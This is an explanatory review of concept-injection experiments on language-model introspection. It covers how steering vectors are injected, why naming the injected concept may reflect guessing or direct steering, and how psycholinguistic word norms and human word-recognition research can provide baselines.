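# Word norms as baselines for what language models say about injected or hidden concepts

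## Why does naming an injected concept correctly not show that the model read its own state?

Concept injection tests whether a language model can introspect, that is, report on its own internal states. An experimenter plants a concept, say "bread", in the model's internal computations, asks the model whether it notices anything, and checks whether the answer mentions bread. Because the experimenter chose the concept, the right answer is known, unlike with ordinary questions about a model's "thoughts". The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first put online in October 2025. The paper reports a limited and unreliable ability to introspect.

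A model can name an injected concept correctly for several reasons, including a lucky guess. People asked to name a word without any clue tend to choose common, concrete, typical ones, and language models seem to do something similar. Psychologists have published tables, called word norms, that give each word a count or an average human rating for such properties. Researchers can use these tables to estimate which words a model would have named anyway, and so how strongly a correct name suggests that the model read its own state.

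### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers then revises. The residual stream is this list as it passes from one layer to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers per token. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model often used in this research, has 62 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

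Many concepts correspond to directions in this space of numbers. To find the direction for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for 100 other words, among them desks, honey and courage. What remains is the steering vector, *v*. Injecting it means adding it to the activations *h* at some layer, multiplied by a strength *α*:

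h' = h + αv

With three numbers instead of thousands, adding a vector of (0.5, 0, 1) at strength 2 to an activation of (1, 0, −2) gives (2, 0, 0). The later layers then compute from the altered list. Strengths are not comparable across papers. Lindsey multiplied the vector by 1, 2, 4 and 8, whereas Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, set its size relative to the activation, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation.

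The technique is called "steering" because people usually use it to change what a model writes. Adding enough of the bread vector during an ordinary conversation makes the model start to write about bread. A model that correctly names bread as the injected concept may therefore be showing this same effect, without having read its own state.

### One trial

Lindsey's trial opens with a message whose writer claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inside of neural networks. The writer says they can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind, and will inject a thought about a specific word on 50% of trials and nothing on the rest. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok." The writer then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues for every later token, including those in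 the model's answer.

In this set-up, the prompt tells the model that the content is a word, so answering "yes" more or less commits it to producing one. The vector is also still active when the model produces that word.

The concepts came from a list of 50 words that includes bread, milk and dust as well as secrecy, xylophones and dirigibles. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent and claim an injection before naming the concept, so an answer that began with the word itself failed. The grader also accepted a closely related concept in place of the exact word.

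At the best setting, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and strength 2, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, Anthropic's production models made no false claims in 100 trials. The 20% is rough because its standard error with 50 trials is nearly six percentage points, and choosing the best of many settings after the fact tends to inflate the result. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who ran a similar test on models that also take images, guarded against this by choosing the setting on 50 concepts and then testing 100 new ones. Gemma 3 27B scored 38% on the first set and 33% on the second, a drop that chance alone could also produce.

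### Detecting and naming

The 20% counts answers in which the model both claims that something was injected (detection) and names the right concept (identification). Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Their detection rate is the probability that the model claims an injection when there is one, whatever concept it then names. To measure forced identification, they write the start of the answer themselves ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and look at how the model completes it. In Gemma 3 27B, detection worked best when they injected in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving towards the late layers.

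A model can often report that a concept was injected yet rarely name it. In experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections and gave the exact word, in an otherwise correct report, in 3.3% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into the much larger Qwen3-235B. The model claimed an injection in 53.9% of usable answers at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. They conclude that the model detects that something happened but not what it was.

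Injection can also bias a model towards answering "yes" when it is asked whether it detects an injected thought. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found that injecting a vector into a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the score of "Yes" for this question, and raised it in the same way for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. At one setting the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy, but the injection had shifted it towards "yes" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Lindsey had asked Claude Opus 4.1 similar unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, but Godet objects that counting answers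 can miss a shift in the underlying scores.

Bias does not fully explain detection either. The same Llama model could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, and a general bias towards "yes" would not help it choose the right sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports above-chance results on a ten-position task in three models. Lederman and Mahowald found that at one setting Qwen3-235B in 29% of trials claimed to feel as though it had hands, but it claimed an injected thought more often still. So some models at some layers probably do detect injections. Word norms provide little evidence about detection, but they bear on the content claim, the model's statement of what the concept is, which can be a guess even when the detection is real.

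### Three routes to "bread"

Suppose the experimenter injects the bread vector and the model answers that it detects a thought about bread.

The answer may come from access, meaning that some computation in the later layers registers that bread is active where nothing in the conversation calls for it, and the name depends on that registration. This is the reading that would justify the word "introspection", and it matches the last of Lindsey's four criteria, which requires the report to derive from an internal representation of the state and not merely translate the state into words. He does not claim to have shown such a representation directly, and most of his indirect evidence comes from detection.

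The model may also have guessed. It answered "yes", whether or not it had detected a disturbance, and then had to produce a word. The guessing prior is the probability of each answer when the model has no information about which concept the experimenter chose. Bread is a common, concrete word, so it may well rank high in that prior. A model that was guessing would have named bread just as readily if the experimenter had injected the vector for dust. Over a varied list of concepts, such guesses will only occasionally be right, but each correct guess looks the same as a correct report of the model's own state.

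The third route is a direct steering effect, in which the vector makes its own word more likely in the output. A token's score is roughly the dot product of the final activations *h* with that token's vector *u*. If *αv* survives to the end of the network, the score of "bread" goes from *u·h* to *u·h* + *α*(*u·v*). An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of "bread", against any word whose score has not changed, by about 148. Once the model has written "the injected thought is about", it needs nothing more than this increase to name the concept. Steering can also combine with guessing, because *u·h* includes any preference the model already had for the word, and a word with a higher initial score needs a smaller increase to be chosen.

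Few people in this debate dispute that the third route exists. Macar, Yang and colleagues find it unsurprising that a model says "bread" after an experimenter adds the bread vector close to the output. Lindsey likewise finds it interesting when a model notices the injection, but regards naming the concept as what steered models usually do. In one of his transcripts, with the ocean vector active, the model named the concept while denying the injection: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept also appeared more often in answers to the unrelated yes-or-no questions as the injection strength increased.

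Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention produces a correct report by a path that does not run through the state the report describes. They consider naming a concept "highly susceptible" to this and much less informative than detecting one. A reader of their post argued, and they agreed, that detection could be affected too, since a model inclined to write about the ocean might answer "yes" because doing so lets it bring up the topic. Lindsey then tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 still claimed detection in 18% of 50 trials, which is evidence against the reader's explanation but does not show where the name comes from.

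Lindsey's other criteria do not settle whether the model read its own state. Accuracy requires only that the report be true, so a lucky guess can meet it. Grounding requires that the report change when the state changes. A guess fails that test, but a direct steering effect passes it, since a different vector produces a different word. *Introspection or entropy?* compares this to a thermometer, whose reading is accurate and depends on the temperature, though nobody would credit the thermometer with introspection. Internality, the remaining criterion, requires that the model not work out the concept from its own earlier output, which the grading rule about order is meant to prevent. Even with that rule, a guess or a direct steering effect can still supply the word after a "yes".

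Researchers can measure how often steering alone makes a model say the injected word. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the injection the same but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma 3 27B gave the injected word in 3.3% of trials, against 31.3% when the prompt asked about thoughts. In the four other models where the comparison was possible, the plain request produced the word more often than the question about thoughts did. For those four, the experiment gives no reason to look for an explanation beyond steering. Gemma's result is harder to explain by steering alone, although asking about thoughts may also make the same injection more likely to produce the word.

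### Sham trials contain no guesses

The zero false-positive rate is the most quoted control in this research, and it can seem to rule out guessing. On a sham trial, the experimenter follows the same procedure but injects nothing. If the model never claims an injection on these trials, its claims on the other trials are not just habit. Zero false claims in 100 sham trials puts the true rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report a firmer figure for Gemma 3 27B of 3 false alarms in 972 trials.

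These false-positive rates measure how often the model says "yes" when nothing was injected. They can't show which word it would name in that case, because a model that answers "no" names nothing. Suppose two models detect every injection perfectly, but one reads the concept from its own state and the other always names bread. Both have a false-positive rate of zero, and both are right whenever the experimenter injects bread. They differ only on trials with other concepts, such as dust or secrecy, which the second model always gets wrong.

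A model's guesses show up on sham trials when it gives false alarms. A version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave false alarms, most often naming "apple" and "elephant", neither of which is on Lindsey's list of 50. Gemma 3 27B gave none until Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded the prompt. It then reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures they showed it with nothing injected, and it named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Both models named concepts when asked, though there was no injected concept to read. A model that stays silent on every sham trial may have the same habit, but an experimenter has to find its guesses another way, by forcing it to name a word or by predicting the word from what is already known about which words come to mind first.

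## Which word norms exist, and what does each one measure?

Psychologists compiled word norms to choose words for experiments on reading, memory and emotion. None of the tables directly measures how likely a word is to be guessed, but each measures something that probably correlates with it. The tables do not all suggest the same words as likely guesses.

People talk about apples and justice far more than about xylophones, so a guesser drawn to common words would rarely say "xylophone". Apples and xylophones can be seen and touched, but justice can't, so a guesser drawn to concrete words would avoid "justice". Apple is also one of the first fruits people think of, whereas someone asked for a musical instrument is more likely to say "piano" or "guitar" than "xylophone". Because "apple" is common, concrete and typical of its category, it is a likely guess, but a researcher who sees a model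 say it learns little about which of these properties is responsible.

### Frequency

A frequency norm is a count of how often each word appears in a large body of text, or corpus. Brysbaert and New (2009, *Moving beyond Kučera and Francis*) compiled the standard count for American English, SUBTLEX-US, from the subtitles of 8,388 films and television episodes, which contain 51.0 million words. They used subtitles because these mostly record people talking to each other, whereas authors and editors of books polish the language and avoid repeating words. Their data file, *SubtlexUS*, lists 74,286 words with the number of occurrences per million words and the percentage of films that contain each word. The percentage helps identify words like "drake" and "prince", which occur very often in a few films because a character has that name.

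Brysbaert and New tested the counts against lexical decision times, which measure how quickly people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Over 31,201 words, subtitle frequency and word length together explained 62.3% of the variance in these times. The count that most psychologists still used, which Kučera and Francis had based on one million words of text from 1961, explained 57.7%. A count from Internet newsgroups explained 63.4%, slightly more than the subtitles, though the subtitles did better for short words. All these figures concern recognizing printed words, which is a different task from coming up with a word from nothing, so they only indirectly support using frequency to predict guesses.

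Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, and counts per million are awkward because most words in a large corpus occur less than once per million. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, therefore proposed the Zipf scale, which takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf:

Zipf = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3

Each one-point increase on the Zipf scale means that a word is ten times as common. "Dumpling" has a value of about 3, "muffin" 4, "bedroom" 5 and "day" 6, and only a few words such as "the" and "you" reach 7. The boundary between rare and common words lies between 3 and 4. The word "play", for example, occurs 18,081 times in SUBTLEX-US. Dividing by the corpus size of 51.0 million words gives 354.5 occurrences per million. The base-10 logarithm of that is 2.55, and adding 3 gives a Zipf value of 5.55. A word that occurs only 51 times in the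 same corpus has a value of 3.

Zero has no logarithm, so a word that never occurs in a corpus would have no Zipf value. To give it one, Van Heuven and colleagues add one to every count and slightly increase the assumed size of the corpus. An unseen word then gets a Zipf value of 0.70 in their British corpus of 201 million words, but 2.23 in the part of it that comes from programmes for preschool children. The same formula gives 1.29 for SUBTLEX-US. If a researcher mixed values from the two British lists, two words with counts of zero could appear to differ more than thirtyfold in frequency. Taking all the values from one source is safer. One such source is the Python library wordfreq, which returns Zipf values directly, according to its PyPI page.

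Word frequency can predict guesses only among words that would make sense as an answer. The most common words in English are "the", "I" and "you", but "the" is not a plausible answer when someone is asked to name a thought. Frequencies also depend on the corpus. Film subtitles use "dad", "bye", "sir" and "booze" much more often than newsgroups do, and "text", "web" and "node" less often. Language models learn mostly from written text, much of it from the web, so newsgroup counts may suit them better than film counts. Counts from the model's own training text would be best, but companies seldom publish that text.

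### Concreteness and the senses

The best-known human ratings of concreteness come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014). A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, such as "sing" for "sang" and "singing". The table covers 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions such as "zebra crossing". More than 4,000 people rated lists of about 300 words each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The scale runs from 1 (abstract), for words whose meaning depends on language, to 5 (concrete), for words whose meaning comes from experience. The instructions use "couch" as an example of a word one can explain by pointing to the object, and "justice" as an example of a word that only other words can explain. Most scores are averages of about 25 ratings, and the table leaves out words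 that more than 15% of the raters did not know.

For the 3,935 words that are also in the MRC database, an older British collection, the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some typical values are 1.41 for "equality", 1.71 for "religion", 3.34 for "atom" and 4.17 for "sailing". If a model tends to guess concrete words, its wrong answers should come mostly from the upper part of this scale. Among the false alarms in the previous section, "apple" and "elephant" fit this pattern. "Temptation" and "loyalty" do not, but in those cases a picture had suggested the answer.

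Brysbaert and colleagues asked raters to consider all the senses as well as actions, but the raters seem to have thought mainly of sight and touch. Concreteness correlates at 0.45 with how strongly people experience a thing through sight, 0.41 through touch and −0.26 through hearing. "Deafening" averaged 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, about the same as "equality" and "religion". A model that tended to guess words for sounds would therefore appear, on this scale, to prefer abstract words.

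*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* avoid this problem by rating each sense separately. They cover 39,707 concepts, with ratings from 3,500 people. Six scales measure perception (touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body), and five measure action with different parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. A word's score on its strongest sense has predicted the speed of word recognition more reliably than concreteness has. The same score could show whether a model tends to name things that people can perceive through any sense, or only things they can see.

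### Feelings and childhood words

Valence is how pleasant a feeling a word evokes, and arousal is how intense that feeling is. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) contains ratings of both on 9-point scales from 1,827 people, with at least 18 ratings for most words. The third scale, dominance, measures how much a word makes people feel in control. Dominance ratings follow valence ratings so closely that Warriner and colleagues doubt whether dominance is a separate dimension.

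The split-half reliability of the ratings, the correlation between averages from two halves of the raters, was 0.91 for valence but only 0.69 for arousal. Random error in a rating lowers its correlation with anything else, multiplying it by roughly the square root of the reliability. Even if arousal completely determined a model's guesses, a researcher would measure a correlation of about 0.83 (√0.69), compared with 0.96 for valence. So if arousal is only weakly related to a model's guesses, noise in the ratings may be part of the reason. Best–worst scaling, in which people see a few words at a time and pick the ones highest and lowest on the property in question, reduces this noise. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, used it for more than 20,000 words and reports much more reliable scores than in earlier collections.

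Researchers could use valence ratings, which measure how pleasant a word is, to check whether a model prefers pleasant words. But common English words tend to be more pleasant than rare ones, so a model that simply picked common words would also seem to prefer pleasant ones. In the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, the most frequent words score about two points higher than the least frequent.

Age of acquisition is the age at which people learn a word. *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words* (Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert, 2012) reports adults' estimates of this age for 30,121 nouns, verbs and adjectives. The average estimates agree closely with ratings that students gave in a laboratory, correlating at 0.93 for 2,500 one-syllable words. They also help predict lexical decision times. *age-of-acquisition norms for over 50 thousand English words* (Brysbaert, 2012),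 a notice to fellow linguists, reports that they account for 5% of the variance after controlling for frequency, length and similarity to other words. *Test-based age-of-acquisition norms for 44 thousand English word meanings* (Brysbaert and Biemiller, 2016) instead uses tests of which meanings children know at different ages.

Age of acquisition can affect a language model's guesses only indirectly, through its training text. Words that children learn early, such as "apple" and "elephant", also appear in the picture books, language lessons and simple examples in that text. "Xylophone" may be another such word, since English alphabet books rely on it for the letter X. If a model named xylophones more often than the word's frequency would suggest, this could be the reason.

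### Typicality and association

Some norms describe how a word relates to a category. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published students' ratings, on a 7-point scale, of how good an example each item was of its category. Among fruits, "apple" and "orange" scored close to the best possible rating. Other researchers give people a category and ask them to list its members. Battig and Montague published the classic American set of these lists in 1969, and Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published an updated version in 2004 with 70 categories, including diseases and occupations.

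*Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) combines the two approaches. British participants had 60 seconds to name as many members of each category as they could, and a separate group rated how typical the answers were. The norms include more than 2,000 different answers, and 50 of the 117 categories are abstract, a type that earlier collections largely neglected. For each answer, the norms give the number of people who produced it, its average position in their lists, and the number who produced it first. The number who produced it first is the measure closest to a single guess. A typicality rating is less like a guess, because the rater judges a word that someone else supplied.

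Lindsey's prompt tells the model that the thought is about a specific word but gives no category. Category norms can then predict which fruit a model would name if it named a fruit, but not how often it would name one. In symbols:

P(apple) = P(fruit) × P(apple | fruit)

If a model names fruits in 10% of its guesses, and half of those are apples, the guessing prior for "apple" is 5%. Naming norms can help estimate the share of fruit guesses that are apples, but the share of all guesses that are fruits has to come from the model's own answers.

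In free-association norms, people see a cue word rather than a category and give the first word that comes to mind. The University of South Florida norms cover about 5,000 cues, and Small World of Words, a later online project, covers more than 12,000 English cues with up to three answers per person. Counting how many different cues lead to a given word shows how easily it comes to mind in general, which is close to what a guessing prior measures. The norms can also show where the prompt itself suggests an answer, since a model that has just read about thoughts, minds and injections may name something associated with those words.

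Associations also affect grading, because Lindsey's grader accepted closely related concepts as well as exact matches. This helps guesses more for some concepts than for others. The guess "water" is closely related to many concepts, including oceans, rain and rivers, while few common words are closely related to "xylophone".

| Property | Coverage | Source of the numbers | Reliability or validity | Habit it could reveal |
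|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 74,286 words | Counts in 51 million words of subtitles | With word length, explains 62% of variance in lexical decision times | Naming common words |
| Concreteness | 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Correlates at 0.92 with older ratings | Naming things one can see or touch |
| Valence | 13,915 words | Ratings from 1 to 9 | Split-half reliability 0.91 | Naming pleasant things |
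| Arousal | 13,915 words | Ratings from 1 to 9 | Split-half reliability 0.69 | Naming exciting things |
| Age of acquisition | 30,121 words | Adults' estimates of the age of learning | Correlates at 0.93 with laboratory ratings | Naming words from childhood |
| Sensory strength | 39,707 concepts | Ratings on 11 scales | Varies by scale | Naming things perceived by a particular sense |
| Category naming | Over 2,000 items in 117 categories | Lists that people produce in 60 seconds | Varies by category | Naming the first example of a kind |
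| Free association | About 5,000 to 12,000 cues | First words that come to mind | Varies by cue | Naming what the prompt suggests |

### Weaknesses of the ratings

These properties are correlated. Words that people learn early tend to be common, and in Warriner and colleagues' data, pleasant words are learned earlier (a correlation of −0.23), are more frequent (0.18) and are slightly more concrete (0.11). These three correlations are small, but together they make it hard to tell which property influences a guesser's answers. If a model's wrong answers are more concrete than the injected words, they are probably also more common, so frequency alone may explain the pattern.

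A researcher can compare words of equal frequency, or include several norms in one statistical model, but both methods depend on accurate measurements. Brysbaert and New repeat a warning from earlier reading research that when the frequency count is poor, words that appear to match in frequency may not, and an apparent effect of some other property can actually be an effect of frequency. Counts from film subtitles could similarly be a poor measure of how common words are in a language model's training text, in which case part of the effect of frequency will appear to be an effect of concreteness.

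Averages near the middle of the concreteness scale are also misleading. Suppose that 13 of 25 raters give a word a 5 and the other 12 give it a 1. The average is 3.08, although nobody thought the word was moderately concrete. For nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the average doesn't reflect the ratings people gave, and many of the supposedly abstract words in memory experiments are words on which raters disagree. Brysbaert and colleagues publish the standard deviation beside each average, so researchers can spot these words. In the example it is about 2, but it would be zero if everyone had chosen 3. Comparing only words that raters agree are concrete or abstract is safer than treating the scale as a continuous measure, though it leaves fewer words to work with.

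When raters disagree, it is often because the word has several meanings. They saw the words in a list, without a sentence, and had to choose a meaning themselves. For example, "can" scores 365 in the MRC database, slightly below the middle of its 100 to 700 scale. In the newer ratings it scores 4.55 out of 5, presumably because more people thought of a tin can than of the verb. "Patient" moved in the opposite direction, from above the middle of the scale to below it.

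A word's ambiguity sometimes makes little difference to its rating. Reijnierse (2019) cites older ratings in which "organ" scored 5.39 as a body part and 5.64 as a musical instrument. Ambiguity matters more when one meaning is a metaphor. In *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*, Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues had 230 people rate 96 nouns in literal and metaphorical meanings, and people rated the metaphorical meanings as less concrete. In an injection experiment, the steering vector comes from activations on a particular text, so it may represent only one meaning or a blend of several. The printed word's rating may therefore not match the injected concept.

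Many answers are missing from the tables. The concreteness ratings leave out proper names and most inflected forms, although they include plurals that are more common than the singular, such as "eyes", or that have their own meaning, such as "glasses". Lindsey's concepts include the plurals "xylophones" and "dirigibles", so a researcher usually has to look up the singular. Using the singular is reasonable for concreteness, since "xylophones" is no more abstract than "xylophone", but it can distort frequency. "Play" has a Zipf value of 5.55, "playing" 5.17, "played" 4.75 and "plays" 4.47. Combining the four counts gives 5.77. Brysbaert and New found little benefit in combining the forms to predict lexical decision times. The choice could matter more for a model's guesses, because an experimenter might accept "plays" as a correct answer for "play".

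Phrases are a greater problem, because a count of single words has no entry for "lawn mower" or "hot air balloon", and the 2,896 two-word expressions in the concreteness table are a small part of what a model might say. Compounds can also be rare in a corpus just because people write them as two words. Frequency also understates how familiar some everyday objects are. "Nectarine", "thimble" and "wineglass" are familiar to nearly everyone but rare in subtitles, because people use these things far more than they talk about them. A model may therefore name them more often than you would expect from their counts.

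Most of these resources cover English. NoRaRe, a database of norms and ratings, links tables from many studies by concept, so a researcher can look up the same concept in more than one language if someone has collected ratings in those languages.

### Ratings from language models

Language models can fill in ratings that nobody has collected. Researchers usually give a model much the same instructions that human raters received and ask it to reply with a number. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 for several kinds of judgment, including how similar two words are and how strongly a word in context relates to each perceptual sense. GPT-4's ratings correlated positively with human ratings in every dataset, in some cases at least as well as individual people agreed with each other.

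Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, tested the later GPT-4o on phrases. Its concreteness ratings correlated at about 0.8 with human ratings of the same phrases, which corresponds to 64% of the variance. The two human collections correlated at 0.92, or 85% of the variance, but they cover single words, which may be easier to rate. The team later published model ratings for 126,397 words and 63,680 phrases. Similar work exists for other languages, including a 2025 collection for Modern Standard Arabic, listed in the online directory *Psycho/Neurolinguistic Databases & Resources*, in which people rated about 2,400 words and language models extended the ratings to some 30,000 more.

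For injection experiments, the main benefit is that a researcher can get a rating for every concept on the list and every answer a model gives, including plurals, names and phrases. The prompt can also specify a meaning, so "organ" the instrument and "organ" the body part get separate ratings.

The correlations may overstate how accurate the new ratings are. Tables of human ratings have been on the Internet for years, and a model may have learned some of the published numbers during training. Its ratings would then agree best with human ones on words that people have already rated, where a model isn't needed. A fairer test would compare the model's ratings with new human ratings of words or phrases that no earlier table contains. Asking one model 25 times also does not replace asking 25 people, because the spread of the model's answers may not show where people would interpret a word differently.

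Trott also substituted model ratings for human ones in statistical analyses. The effects kept the same direction, but some changed significantly in size. Model ratings are therefore probably good enough for finding out whether a model prefers concrete words. They are more of a problem for estimating how many correct answers come from guessing, since that estimate depends on the size of the preference.

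Using a model's ratings to explain its own guesses can also mislead, because the same quirk of training may affect both. If training has made "elephant" unusually prominent in a model, for example, the model may rate elephants as more familiar than people do and also name them more often when it guesses. The ratings would then predict the guesses very well, partly because of the shared quirk. Ratings from an unrelated model reduce this problem but may not remove it, since different companies train on much of the same text. Human ratings for at least part of the list provide an independent check.

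A researcher can also measure a model's preferences more directly by having it name a word many times with nothing injected. This works well for words the model names often, such as "apple". But a word that it names once in 10,000 guesses will probably not appear in 1,000 answers. For words this rare, a norm can still help distinguish a rare guess from an almost impossible one.

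## What does research on people show about naming things they barely perceived, or did not perceive at all?

Word norms can serve as a baseline for a model's answers only if guesses follow them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied whether people's guesses do, because they faced the same ambiguity. A person who correctly names a word after a very brief glimpse may have read it, made out a few letters and filled in the rest, or just said a likely word.

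### Common words need shorter glimpses

People recognize common words more easily than rare ones, which psychologists call the word-frequency effect. According to *The word frequency effect in word processing*, by Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers, it was first described more than 80 years ago. Howes and Solomon started a long argument about its cause with their measurements in 1951. They used a tachistoscope, a device that shows a word for a controlled fraction of a second. The experimenter starts with an exposure too short for reading and lengthens it step by step until the person names the word. That last exposure time is the word's recognition threshold.

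Hay (1963), in *Investigation of Two Determinants of the Practice Effect in Tachistoscopic Word Recognition*, reviews this early research. Howes and Solomon measured the recognition thresholds of 75 words with 20 people, and found that the threshold time fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a word's frequency. They suggested that people are readier to say common words, and did not conclude that common words are easier to see. Howes (1954), in *On The Interpretation Of Word Frequency As A Variable Affecting Speed*, made explicit the assumption that a word's frequency in a large count represents the average probability that a participant will produce it, which is the guessing prior.

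The argument mattered because other psychologists were using thresholds to study personality. In 1948 Postman, Bruner and McGinnies had reported that people recognize words related to their own values at shorter exposures, and proposed that perception selects what a person cares about. McGinnies then found that taboo words took longer to recognize than neutral ones, and proposed that the mind defends itself against them. Howes and Solomon replied that the taboo words were also rarer, and that participants might hold back a taboo word until they were sure of it. When they repeated the study of values with common and rare words matched in frequency across values, frequency had a large effect and values had no significant effect overall. Values still made a difference for rare words. Solomon and Howes attributed this to reading habits, since someone who cares about religion reads more about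 it and so sees its rare words more often than a general word count suggests.

To avoid relying on general word counts, Solomon and Postman made up 24 nonsense words in 1952. Participants read and pronounced them from 100 cards, with some words appearing once and others as many as 25 times. Words they had read more often had lower recognition thresholds in a tachistoscope. The largest difference was between new nonsense words and those they had read just once.

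This experiment controlled how often people had met each word, but reading a word aloud gives practice in both seeing it and saying it. Postman and Conger tried to separate the two with three-letter strings such as "for", which is a word but also part of longer words such as "foreign". Thresholds depended on how often the string occurs as a word, and not noticeably on how often its letters occur together inside other words, so seeing the letters often was apparently not enough to lower the threshold. Neisser's results suggested instead that practice in seeing the word mattered. People who had just studied a list of words recognized those words sooner, but not their homonyms, which sound the same and so need the same spoken response. But when Ross and colleagues repeated Neisser's experiment, the homonyms also tended to have lower thresholds. Hay considers neither version an adequate test,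 because a homonym differs from the original word in both appearance and meaning.

### A recognition experiment without words

In *Vexierversuch* (a German term for a trial that tricks the participant), Goldiamond and Hawkins (1958) used Solomon and Postman's training, so each participant had read some nonsense words many times and others only once or twice. After an unrelated activity, they told participants that the same words would appear very briefly on a screen and asked them to name what they saw. No words appeared, but the experimenters had chosen a "correct" nonsense word in advance for each series of exposures, and they recorded when the participant first said it.

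These "thresholds" followed the usual pattern of falling with the logarithm of the number of times the participant had read the word in training, although there was nothing to recognize. Participants tended to answer with the words they had practised most, so those answers matched the experimenters' list sooner.

The step-by-step procedure helps to produce this result, because every longer exposure gives the participant another guess. If a guesser gives a particular answer with probability *p* each time, the first match comes after 1/*p* guesses on average. Suppose people guess each nonsense word in proportion to how often they have read it. A word that was on 25 of the 100 cards would come up after four guesses on average, and a word that was on only one card after 100. An experimenter who thinks the words are really on the screen would conclude that people see the more common word much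 sooner.

The experiment shows that a preference for familiar answers can produce a word-frequency effect by itself, but not that this preference explains the effect when words do appear. Participants who have just learned two dozen nonsense words have few possible answers, so even a blind guess is often right. Someone naming an unknown English word has thousands of possible answers, so a blind guess will almost never be right, however strongly the guesser prefers common words.

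### Fragments, guesses and thresholds

In the simplest account, pure guessing, people either perceive a word completely or perceive nothing and say whatever word comes to mind. In this account, they perceive rare and common words equally well, so the whole advantage of common words comes from the guesses.

A more plausible account is that people perceive part of a word and guess the rest. In a 1917 experiment that Hay describes, Wilkins flashed "talder powcum" for between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and people tended to read it as "talcum powder". Solomon and Postman proposed that this happens with single words too. After a short exposure, the viewer has seen only a fragment that several words share, and says the most familiar of them. This answer is often correct when the word shown is common, but when it is rare, the viewer says a more common word until a longer exposure reveals more letters.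 Savin's 1963 study of speech supported a similar account, since listeners who misheard a word usually gave a more common word that sounded like it.

In the third account, a shifted criterion, each word in memory collects evidence and becomes available as an answer once that evidence passes a threshold, so people are not guessing after perception has failed. Common words need less evidence because their thresholds are lower. Morton (1969), in *Interaction of Information in Word Recognition*, called these evidence collectors "logogens". They count evidence from the stimulus and from the context without distinguishing between the two. Because the count is noisy, a common word can pass its threshold when the stimulus was something else.

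Broadbent tested these accounts in 1967 by looking at wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners in a noisy room correctly report 60% of common words and 30% of rare ones. If they perceive both equally well and the difference comes purely from guessing, they perceive 30% of the common words and guess on the other 70%, and about three in seven of these guesses have to be right. But a listener who spreads guesses over 1,000 common words would give 999 wrong common words for every correct one. Real listeners make far too few errors of this kind for pure guessing to explain their success.

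Guessing from fragments does better, because a fragment rules out most words. But a preference for common words also increases wrong answers. If a fragment fits two common words equally well, a listener who always chooses a common word is right only half the time. If it fits just one common word, listeners will usually name that word correctly, but then most rare words have no common rival either, and listeners should do nearly as well on those. A simple fragment account therefore cannot easily explain why people can be very accurate on common words and much less accurate on rare ones. Broadbent concluded that a shifted criterion fitted the data better. *Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970) summarizes Broadbent's and Morton's analyses the same way.

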